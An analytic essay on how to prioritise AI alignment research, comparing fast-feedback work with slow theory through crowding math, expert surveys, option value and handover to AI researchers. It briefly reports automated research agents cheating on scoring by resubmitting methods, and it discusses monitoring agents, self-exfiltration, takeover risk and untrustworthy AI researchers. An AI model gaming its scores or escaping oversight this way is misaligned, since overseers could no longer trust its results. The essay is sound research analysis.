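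A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* accuses Wentworth of rejecting real progress because it isn't a complete solution. The commenter compares him to the language researchers who insisted for years that neural networks only imitated understanding, and then had to concede that they were a big step forward. Wentworth answers that work on today's models should count only if it will still be relevant once the rest of the problem is solved, and that most of it fails this test. He makes an exception for interpretability, which he thinks could plausibly handle the core problems given about ten times as much time as there seems to be. On that subject, he and the commenter disagree mainly about whether there is enough time.

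Another commenter points out that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so many of them must be wrong, and that sticking with a doomed approach has probably done as much harm as chasing easy results. A later reviewer of the essay says that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". This is a fair reply, and close to premise 3. But a problem can be tractable for the field and still offer little to one more person, and the reviewer doesn't consider how many people already work on these problems.

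### When an empty field is a warning

If theory has few researchers because capable people tried it and gave up, its low headcount should also lower a newcomer's estimate of its tractability. Suppose a newcomer starts out thinking that doubling the effort on theory is equally likely to solve 2% of the problem or none of it, which gives an expected figure of 1%. They then learn that hardly anyone works on theory, which they think had a 90% chance of happening if theory is hopeless but only a 30% chance if it isn't. The probability that progress is possible falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or one in four, and the expected figure falls to 0.5%.

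The warning has halved their estimate of tractability. But if the field has 10 people where they expected 40, it is also four times as neglected as they thought, so the next researcher is worth twice as much as they had estimated. The warning would outweigh the small headcount only if the field were far more likely to stay empty when the theory is hopeless than when it isn't.

That depends on why people stayed away. Several replies to Wentworth give reasons unrelated to whether the theory can succeed. If good work shows no results for years, funders can't easily tell whom to support. Junior researchers on six-month grants need papers. One commenter recalls people saying openly, about five years earlier, that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat and have friends.

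Another commenter says many people concluded that every approach like agent foundations was doomed after MIRI, which had pioneered the field, more or less declared defeat. The commenter thinks they were wrong, partly because MIRI was poorly organised and didn't engage enough with earlier research. If the commenter is right, dozens of people staying away may reflect one institute's judgment rather than dozens of independent ones.

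On the other side, one critic calls agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and thinks the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. People who left for that reason were judging tractability, and a newcomer should give their judgment some weight.

### New problems and better tools

Crowding gets worse only if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of good problems, and new models keep supplying problems. According to *AI in 2025*, an essay that accompanies Arb's survey, the safety discovery of the year was that different kinds of bad behaviour go together in current models. For example, training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it deceptive and harmful in ways nobody trained it to be. Researchers could study this immediately with ordinary models and short experiments, and the first to do so had little competition.

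A crowd soon arrived. Arb lists 17 papers and posts on the subject within the year. A newcomer who can recognise a new fault early may do very well, but someone who joins after the first dozen papers is back in a crowd. Across the field, the supply of good fast-feedback problems would have to grow by about 21% a year to match the growth in researchers that McAleese reports. Nobody seems to have measured whether it is growing that fast.

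Shared tools also reduce the effort that quick-loop work takes. Chen and colleagues, for instance, used public benchmarks and Petri, an open-source program that holds long conversations with a model to see if it misbehaves. Under logarithmic returns, though, a better tool doesn't increase how much the next researcher adds. Suppose a free tool doubles what everybody gets done. The field immediately gains the progress that comes from doubling its effort. The next researcher also does twice as much, but joins a field that is now doing twice as much, so they add exactly what they would have added without the tool. A tool does more to increase the newcomer's contribution if it opens up projects that nobody could do before.

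### AI researchers on measurable faults

Automation could change all of these numbers, because a company can add a thousand automated researchers much faster than anyone can train a thousand human ones. Chen and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence so far of what automated researchers can do about faults like sycophancy.

Their agents reduced all ten faults they worked on, which also included deception, jailbreaks and power-seeking. To check that the agents hadn't merely learned to score well on their own benchmarks, Chen and colleagues tested each leading method on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. Every method scored better than the untrained model. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in multi-turn tests with Petri.

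For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose their own methods. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical safety and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and together produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours.

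The contest favored the agents. The researchers couldn't test an idea and improve it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a direct comparison, and that researchers at the leading companies might have had stronger ideas.

A second test is better evidence of what the next researcher would add. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human idea each, which the agents could abandon, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so on these faults an experienced person's suggestion added nothing that the agents couldn't supply.

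Each agent also costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours costs about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea, though the agents need graphics processors as well.

But the agents' methods varied little. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Their attempts are therefore not independent, and a hundred agents could all fail together if the standard approach is wrong. Some agents also cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

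### AI researchers on open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder kind of task. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote each paper review an agent's written answer. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

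Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model Chen and colleagues used, and had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for graphics processors. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and fixed nearly every technical fault they encountered. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

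The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own first ones, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, who reviewed its paper, said that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

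Criticism of the drafts from other AI systems didn't help much. These AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent started over, and both finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed the second task in much the same way, but the team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

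Both questions had fast feedback, since the agents could run an experiment and see the result within hours. But neither had a score that showed whether the agents were getting closer to a good answer. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people had already chosen the fault, picked several benchmarks for it and checked that they worked. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their gains didn't generalise.

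### Do cheap AI researchers crowd people out?

An AI researcher that does the same work as a person counts as one more researcher in the formula for marginal value. In the worked example, 90 people work on the fast problem and 10 on the slow one. If AI agents now did the work of another 810 people on the fast problem but couldn't yet do any of the theory on the slow one, one more person on the fast problem would add a tenth as much value as before, and the slow problem's advantage would rise from about 4.5 to about 45. If AI systems could do the theory as well, the advantage would shrink again.

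The result is different if people must supply something the agents can't. Suppose a person takes one month to build a good test for a fault and nine months to find a fix, and so fixes 1.2 faults a year. If agents can find the fix in two days, the person can start on the next test immediately and contribute to nearly 12 fixes a year. Automation makes this person's work about ten times as valuable, at least until no faults worth testing for remain.

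The two experiments suggest that both things will happen, to different people. A researcher who would spend the year thinking of new ways to train sycophancy out of a model is competing directly with agents at $4 an hour, and a funder should probably buy the agents' time instead. Other researchers can find a fault nobody has identified, build a test for it that a model can't easily game, and tell whether a high score is meaningful. The agents in both studies either depended on this kind of work or did it badly.

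This second kind of work could become crowded too. Hundreds of people already do quick-loop research, and many of them would switch to building tests if that were more valuable. Building tests may also be slower than the work it replaces. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when agents work for days at a time, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. If so, once AI researchers have dealt with the faults that show up in half an hour, more of the work left for human researchers will have slow feedback.

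## What expert ratings of importance and tractability show

The headcounts roughly show how crowded each kind of work is, but not how important or tractable it is. Researchers' own ratings might be more useful for that. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings for 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, to help funders find the areas where the next dollar would reduce the most risk.

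The survey went to 515 researchers, many of them authors of key papers in these areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose broad categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, skipping any they didn't know well. This produced 546 assessments, about five per area.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning over 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements in addressing this sub-area's underlying challenges".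 O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

| Area | What researchers try to do | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception and scheming | Test whether a model misleads people or pursues hidden plans | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | Build automatic tools that track what agents do | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
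| Eliciting latent knowledge | Get a model to report what it knows when people can't check | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 8 |
| Access control | Restrict who can reach a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | Use weaker AI systems to train stronger ones, splitting hard tasks into parts people can check | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 | 9 |
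| Defending against jailbreaks | Stop prompts that get around safety training | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |
| Embedded agency | Model agents that are part of the world they reason about | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| Double descent | Explain why very large networks can still generalise well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |

### Evaluation, theory and security

Experts gave practical evaluation work the highest promise scores. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. The top area was forecasting which new abilities models will gain as developers make them larger.

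Theoretical areas scored much lower, but the three lowest areas, including double descent, are about why neural networks learn as well as they do. Embedded agency, the area closest to Demski's theory of stable aims, ranked 59th of the 76 areas with enough ratings to score. It belongs to a category of six theoretical areas, none of which reached an average of 4 on either question, even though the raters had chosen the category as matching their expertise.

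The low tractability ratings give premise 3 some support. But respondents also rated embedded agency lower on importance, so on average they didn't see it as a very important problem with poor returns. The ratings show much clearer cases of that in security engineering. O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas that averaged at least 4 for importance but noticeably less for tractability. Six of them are about security, and embedded agency isn't on the list. Access control has the largest gap, at 2.00 points, followed by supply-chain integrity (making sure nobody has tampered with the hardware and software a model depends on) at 1.57. The list also includes eliciting latent knowledge (1.00) and iterated distillation and amplification (0.78).

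Slow feedback doesn't obviously explain the security gaps. A team hired to attack a company's systems can often find out within weeks whether a barrier holds, but O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programs lasting several years. Jailbreak defences can be tested even faster, since anyone can try an attack in minutes, yet they got the same tractability rating as eliciting latent knowledge. Only four people rated them, but this is still a reason not to treat a low rating as a sign of slow feedback.

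### What the tractability question measured

O'Brien and colleagues asked what an extra $10 million would achieve, so they measured marginal tractability, which already accounts for crowding. The low rating for jailbreak defences could therefore mean that the problem is hard or that many people already work on it.

Multiplying a promise score by neglectedness would therefore be a mistake. Suppose two problems are equally important, and $10 million would solve 2% of the first and 0.2% of the second, only because the second already has ten times as many researchers. The first is ten times as good a choice, but multiplying by neglectedness would make it look 100 times as good.

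Respondents may not have thought much about crowding, though. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $10 million pays for 25 people for two years. That would triple a field of 12 theorists but add only a fifth to a field of 122. If returns are logarithmic and each doubling brings the same progress in both fields, the small field would solve about six times as large a share of its problem as the large one. Experts who took this into account and still rated theory lower must think it far less tractable per doubling, but those who only considered how hard the subject is might have given the same ratings.

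The two-year limit counts against slow problems by definition. Suppose $10 million spent on theory would produce nothing visible for five years, and then a result that AI developers could use. An expert certain of this would still have to disagree with the tractability statement. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their wording disadvantages such work, but they chose it because funders and policymakers have to make decisions about the near term.

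Asking for agreement also favours reliable work over gambles. Suppose $10 million has a 20% chance of solving half of one problem and is certain to solve 2% of another. Expected progress is 10% on the first and 2% on the second. But an expert would probably disagree that the money "would" bring significant advances on the first, and might strongly agree that it would on the second.

### Calculating with scores from 1 to 5

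A promise score multiplies ratings of how strongly people agree with statements about an area's importance and marginal tractability. These ratings don't measure amounts, so the score isn't a product of the two quantities. Someone who strongly agrees with a statement doesn't think the area is 25% more important than someone who merely agrees does. People can convert 80,000 Hours' scores back into an estimate of the good done, but not promise scores.

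The order of the areas can depend on how the answers are numbered. Preventing models from copying themselves out of their developers' systems averaged 4.00 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, which gives it a promise score of 11.00, just ahead of embedded agency at 10.96. If the five answers were numbered 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, every average would fall by one point, and embedded agency would be ahead by 5.32 to 5.25.

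Promise scores also can't show very large differences. The score for evaluating deception is 1.8 times the score for embedded agency, but one field can easily be more than ten times as crowded as another. The importance statement has a similar limit, because a problem that might kill 200 people and one that might end humanity could both get a 5. If slow problems matter more because their worst outcomes are so much worse, these ratings would not reflect most of the difference, so they are a poor test of premise 1.

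### Few raters, who chose their own subjects

Of the 76 scored areas, 62 had between three and nine raters for importance. The top-ranked area had three raters, who all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues did not score the other 29 areas, including every area of fairness, ethics, accountability and privacy, because too few people had rated them.

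Different people rated different areas, so a high score may partly reflect generous raters. Respondents may also favour their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues are encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but most researchers probably believe this about the field they chose.

An average can also hide disagreement. Twelve people rated the tractability of research on AI designs whose safety can be verified. Their ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so many must have been close to one end of the scale or the other, even though the average of 3.33 looks like mild approval. For monitoring AI agents, the standard deviation was about 0.7.

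The published list of the 15 most promising areas also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say they required an average of at least 4 on both questions, but safety in interactions between several AI systems (3.86) and how language models reason (3.50) are on the list despite scoring below 4 on tractability. Two areas that qualify are missing: transparency and communication protocols (4.00 and 4.25), and aligning AI with people who hold different values (4.00 on both). The list seems to consist of the 15 areas with the highest promise scores, whether or not they meet the requirement.

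With so few raters, an area's exact rank means very little. The general preference for evaluation is more credible because it also appears in the areas with the most raters. Sixteen people rated research on detecting hidden or unmeasured model abilities, giving it averages of 4.38 and 4.25 with little disagreement. A funder who wants visible results within two years has reasonable grounds for preferring this work to agent foundations, but these ratings don't settle the choice for a funder who can wait ten years.

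### Separate rankings for AI security

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) ranks its priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The agenda is a joint project of the AI security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and several others. The team interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people refined and scored the most promising priorities. Seven more experts judged how difficult each would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combines importance, the effort required and how much others are already doing, so multiplying it by importance would count importance twice.

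| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | Hub of trusted tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for staged attacks on AI systems |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for AI agents |
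| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models of AI attacking its own host systems |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
| 7 | Audits of AI companies and systems | Security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | Analysis of how AI abilities affect society |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Standard terminology |
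| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

Only two priorities are on both lists. The other eight of the ten most important may still deserve a lot of money eventually, but these experts think the next unit of effort would achieve more elsewhere. We would expect this from the argument for fast problems, but feedback doesn't seem to be the main reason for it. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the most important priorities tend to need deep technical research or action by governments or large institutions.

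Some of them may have slow feedback too. If nobody steals a model, a government can't easily tell whether its deterrence strategy worked or nobody was going to try. But engineers can use today's hardware to test confidential computing, which protects a model while a chip is running it. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents also rated confidential computing much higher for importance (4.57) than for tractability (3.43), so two groups of experts have independently reached a similar view.

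Irregular sells security assessments and staged attacks on AI systems, so it could gain financially from the second most cost-effective priority. Its researchers also helped design the workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured the company.

### Earlier ratings

In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas for how much work in them would help prevent AI from threatening humanity's existence. He called the scores "entirely subjective". He gave interpretability 8 out of 10 and agent foundations 3. The score for agent foundations reflected his view that it could be extremely helpful if aimed at real problems, but was also open to misuse.

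Critch scored educational value, though not tractability, and gave agent foundations an 8. He thought it was the best of the ten areas for learning to think about existential risk, because it questions assumptions that other approaches may get wrong. O'Brien and colleagues' two questions barely measure this kind of benefit.

He also estimated how neglected each area was in 2020 and would be in 2030. He expected interpretability's neglect score to fall from 6 to 2, and agent foundations' only from 8 to 7. Multiplying helpfulness by neglect puts interpretability ahead in 2020 (48 to 24) but behind in 2030 (16 to 21). Scores out of ten don't really justify this multiplication either, but it shows how a forecast of crowding could reverse a ranking.

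Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published another set of ratings in 2022, giving each area one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They only included problems that researchers could study through machine learning experiments, so a theory like Demski's is unrated rather than rated low.

Hendrycks and Woodside gave both honest AI and "power-averseness" (getting models to avoid gaining more power than they need) three dots for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. They gave automated moral philosophy the same ratings but only one dot for tractability. They expected honest AI to become less neglected soon. Four years later, Chen and colleagues' AI agents were trying hundreds of ways to reduce deception and power-seeking, so old ratings of neglectedness need checking against the present state of the field.

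### A larger survey of risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. The three rounds gave the experts a chance to correct misunderstandings. A survey of research areas could use the same method, especially for areas where raters disagree as much as they do about verifiable AI designs.

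The experts' average estimates put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming nobody takes further measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%.

These estimates seem high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap a great deal, so the experts don't have to believe this, and adding up their estimates would exaggerate the total danger. Saeri and colleagues describe the estimates as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

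The estimates could help compare the importance of different problems over five years, but they leave out any harm from systems that arrive after 2030. Saeri and colleagues also asked about a future with practical measures in place, where only five risks still had an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10%. That estimate covers what many organisations could achieve together, so it doesn't give the value of one more researcher. The study didn't ask how much a research project would reduce each risk.

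A survey could settle more of the argument by asking the same experts about both fast-feedback and slow-feedback problems. For each problem, they would estimate the share of the danger that another researcher-year would remove by 2030, and the share it would remove eventually. If the eventual share for a slow-feedback problem were much larger, a question about tractability over two years would have missed most of what the researcher could add.

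## What unfinished theory is worth: time left, handover and option value

Someone who starts work on the theory of stable aims today may well not finish it, either because the problem is too hard or because the AI systems that need the theory arrive first. The estimates so far value such work only by the chance that people complete it. Unfinished theory could still be worth something if it gives whoever comes next better options. Many theorists now expect a handover, when AI systems take over research that humans began.

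### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave an early account of option value, the worth of keeping a later choice open, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a planner who can develop wild land now or later. Development is irreversible, but a planner who waits can still develop later, and may know more by then about how much the land is worth wild. Arrow and Fisher showed that the planner should count the lost flexibility against developing now, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

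Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth about $773, so the freedom to wait is worth $173.

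Unfinished theory gives researchers the option to complete it later. Suppose the groundwork takes work worth 3 units now, and completion would take work worth another 20. The finished theory would be worth 100 units if anyone needed it, and there is a 30% chance that someone will. Committing to the whole project today is worth 30 − 23 = 7 units. Doing the groundwork now and completing the theory only if someone needs it is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20) − 3 = 21 units. The option value is the difference of 14 units, which comes from skipping the completion work when nobody needs the theory.

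Even so, the groundwork is worth doing early only if starting later would mean finishing too late, take more than 23 units or produce worse results. If people could start from nothing later, for the same 23 units, and still finish in time, waiting would be worth 0.3 × (100 − 23), or about 23 units, which is slightly better than doing the groundwork now.

Early work can also reveal that a line of theory is hopeless. Suppose a field is about to spend 20 units on an approach that has an even chance of being hopeless, and a little early work would expose half of the hopeless cases. That saves an average of 5 units for other work. The saving comes from abandoning the theory, so it is separate from the option value of being able to complete it. When Moser and colleagues proved that no gate for self-improvement can be perfect, they saved other people the trouble of looking for one, even if nobody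 ever builds on their proof.

### Nesov's argument

Some people who expect powerful AI within a few years conclude that research needing decades is no longer worth doing. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that this doesn't follow. Here is his argument with the implicit steps written out.

1. AI systems will be able to continue alignment research before it is too late for the results to help.
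2. Somebody will set them to work on a line of research that people have already described.
3. Partial human work gives them a better direction than they would have without it.
4. People will be able to rely on what they produce.

*Conclusion:* a line of theory can be worth working on even if human researchers have no hope of finishing it.

Nesov is mostly concerned with the value of partial work. He says any research changes which directions are clear enough to hand over, so people could use even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda to prompt a future AI system. If nobody has written one, they have to rely more on the system's own judgment about what to study. How well they can choose a direction and guide the system depends on how well they already understand the subject. He therefore thinks it can be important to make as much partial progress as possible in the years or months that remain.

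He applies this argument mainly to agent foundations and decision theory, the study of rational choice. The case for interpretability and AI control (ways to keep a system safe even if its aims are bad) depends less on it, because both may have practical uses sooner.

AI systems may or may not be able to continue an unfinished theory. Automated researchers already make progress on measurable faults, but a theory is more like the open questions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where agents dropped sensible ideas after small, weak tests. A commenter under Nesov's post adds that people have to get useful work out of AI researchers "before things fall apart". Getting that work in time is reasonable to expect but not guaranteed.

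### Will anybody choose to continue it?

Nikola Jurkovic, another commenter, points out that AI agents have to pursue the research, which requires the leaders of an AI company to choose it or defer to agents that choose it. If the leaders don't respect a line of research, the work on it will probably be wasted.

Jurkovic concludes that theorists who count on handover should have different priorities from those who expect to finish. They should put a lot of effort into making the agenda credible and getting wide agreement on how it would help. They should also build good relations with AI companies or get credentials that the companies recognise, because companies may for a time want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents. They should leave engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap.

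Wentworth thinks company leaders will matter much less than this. He argues that no company has a significant lead and that the best models don't stay private for long. As long as one leading company sells access, researchers elsewhere can use its models to work on any agenda they like, as they already do. He would advise theorists to learn to use AI researchers productively instead of trying to persuade executives.

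Two commenters doubt that access will stay so open. Lucas Teixeira expects companies to keep more of their computing power for their own research once AI can do that research, which would leave outsiders unable to compete. Thane Ruthenis thinks companies may stop offering their best models to the public once those models are very useful for cyberattacks, or may sell them only to large, wealthy customers. If progress speeds up, a 90-day delay could also mean a much bigger difference in ability. Wentworth replies to Teixeira that at least five companies have plenty of computing power, and he doubts that a shortage would hold back alignment research at all.

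Events in 2026 give Ruthenis some support. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" on a famous problem in September. The model was still not public when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) appeared in late November. In between, a theorist outside the company could have used other strong models on tiling, but not OpenAI's internal one. A wait of a few months would matter a great deal if only one year is left, but little if there are ten.

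### Is a half-finished theory a good guide?

Charbel-Raphaël, also replying to Nesov, accepts that giving a future AI researcher half a paper on decision theory is probably better than giving it nothing, but asks how much better, and what would have to be given up for it. He guesses that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful.

Charbel-Raphaël is highly skeptical that unfinished theory is worth more than the alternatives, partly because it takes time away from them. If only months or a few years are left, hours spent on deep theory can't go to governance or the safety of existing systems. Nesov shows that unfinished theory has some value, but the next researcher needs to know how that compares with the value of other work.

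He also doubts that agent foundations is the right direction. If its basic ideas are wrong, passing them on could entrench them. He suggests that AI researchers might do better with less but higher-quality guidance, perhaps about methods and how to verify results. This is a serious worry for theories that nobody has been able to test. An AI system trained to be helpful may well develop the framework it is given instead of telling people to discard it.

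Finally, he suspects motivated reasoning, since people who have invested years in theory would like an argument that it still matters. That is a good reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument false. Researchers who enjoy quick experiments have a similar motive to reject it.

### Can people rely on the result?

Another commenter, Kajus, says the whole idea depends on a big "if", that people can be confident the future AI researcher is really trying to help them. Haiku goes further and says the AI systems people want help from are misaligned and untrustworthy. Haiku also thinks safety research couldn't keep up with capabilities research even from an equal start, and that governance is much more tractable than technical alignment. On this view, Nesov's argument mainly makes theorists feel better about what they were doing anyway.

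Kabir Kumar objects more specifically that the argument assumes that systems able to give massive help with alignment research won't be very agentic, meaning they won't pursue goals of their own accord. One reply in 2025 was that systems at the time weren't very agentic. That reply is much less convincing now, because the agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues planned and ran their own research for up to two days, and some of them cheated on the scoring.

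The problem is especially awkward for a theory of when to trust AI. If people need the theory to know whether they can trust a system, they can't rely on that system's judgment that the theory is right. They can get around this only if checking the theory is easier than producing it and they can check it without relying on the system.

The commenter Mis-Understandings argues that if AI assistance will arrive soon, the most important things to work on now are a framework for verifying an approach, so that people can hand it off, and evidence about whether the approach will ever work. This would favour doing the hard part of a theory first, such as examining a doubtful assumption, because an AI researcher could prove most of the easy theorems itself.

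### Putting numbers on handover

An invented example can show how these considerations combine. Suppose people have a 20% chance of finishing a theory correctly if there is plenty of time, and a 1% chance if time is short. There is a 60% chance that time is short. The human work then adds

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6 percentage points

to the chance of having a correct theory when it is needed. Now suppose that, if time is short, there is a 30% chance that capable AI researchers pick up the unfinished work. When they do, it raises the chance of correct completion by 10 points compared with what they would have managed from nothing. Handover adds

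0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8 percentage points

The total is 10.4 points, and most of it comes from the possibility that people finish the theory themselves.

| Assumption | Humans finish | Handover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is certainly long | 20 | not counted | 20 |
| Time has a 60% chance of being short | 8.6 | 1.8 | 10.4 |
| Time is certainly short | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Time is certainly short, and a fifth of handed-over theories mislead | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

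Nesov is right that the argument doesn't depend on a good chance of long timelines. If time is certain to be short, handover accounts for three-quarters of the value, but the total is much lower. Handover is worth more than the direct chance of success only for someone who puts the probability that time is short above about 91%.

The last row accounts for Charbel-Raphaël's worry about entrenched errors. If a fifth of the handed-over theories mislead AI researchers, and each does as much harm as one of the others does good, the benefit falls from 3 points to 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8. If half mislead, the benefit is zero, and if more than half do, handing over nothing would be better.

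His tenfold reduction is also fairly close to these figures. If time is certain to be short rather than certain to be long, the value falls by a factor of five, or about seven counting the misleading theories. The reduction would be exactly tenfold if the chance that anyone picks up the work were 10% instead of 30% and none of the work misled.

This can change the choice between fast and slow problems. In the earlier example with 10 researchers on the slow problem and 90 on the fast one, the next researcher added 4.5 times as much on the slow one. If that figure assumed plenty of time, multiplying it by 10.4/20 reduces it to about 2.3. If time is certainly short, multiplying by 4/20 reduces it to 0.9, which makes the fast problem slightly better. The fast problem might lose some value too, but probably less, because its results arrive within weeks.

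### How much time is left?

The answer depends on forecasts, and forecasters disagree. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks to humanity's future, argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that because experts persistently disagree, nobody should plan around a single date, and people should instead spread their probability over a wide range of years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

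Ord points out that even forecasters known for predicting early dates give wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave about a 24% chance that it would arrive after January 2037. A theory finished then would have about a one-in-four chance of being in time by Kokotajlo's forecast and slightly more than a one-in-two chance by Ord's, though the two define the milestone differently.

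Those odds have a moderate effect on the theory's value. In the example above, the theory is worth 8 points if the chance of a long period is 25%, and 12 points if it is 50%. Someone who switches from Ord's forecast to Kokotajlo's should therefore lower their estimate by about a third. Whether people have a 20% or a 2% chance of finishing the theory in a long period would matter much more.

How much good people could do under each timeline matters as well as its probability. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares this for timelines in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work to prevent an AI takeover, it multiplies the reduction in risk by how good the future would be if no takeover happened. One Forethought researcher estimated that the second factor is 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and another estimated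 54%, mainly because they think a sudden transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. Both put 2045 lower than 2035, mostly because authoritarian governments might have more influence by then.

By these estimates, cutting takeover risk by 1 point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced people who can start direct work immediately can probably reduce risk by at least that much more in the 2027 scenario, and should focus on the shorter timeline. It thinks funders should focus nearer to 2035, because it is hard to spend a lot of money well quickly. The estimates are very rough, and the two researchers say they could easily have ranked the short timeline first on a different day.

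According to the same note, people in the 2027 scenario would have little time to use AI researchers before much more capable systems appeared. In the later scenarios, the transition would probably be slower, and people might have human-level AI labour for an extended period. So the example's 30% chance may be too high when time is short, and leaving out handover when time is long makes theory look worse than it is. Suppose people fail to finish in 80% of the long cases, and the same 30% and 10 points apply. Handover would then add another 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 10, or about 1 point.

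David Manheim comments under Nesov's post that superintelligence might still take a long time even if an early form of general AI arrives soon, and that aligning the early systems wouldn't necessarily solve alignment for the later ones. Theorists could then have capable AI assistants and years to use them.

People might also choose to slow AI development. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. If such measures lowered the chance that time is short from 60% to 40%, the theory's direct value would rise from 8.6 to 12.4 points and its handover value would fall from 1.8 to 1.2, so its total value would rise by about 30%. A pause of a few months would help the theory less than it would help fast-feedback work, which can produce many results in that time.

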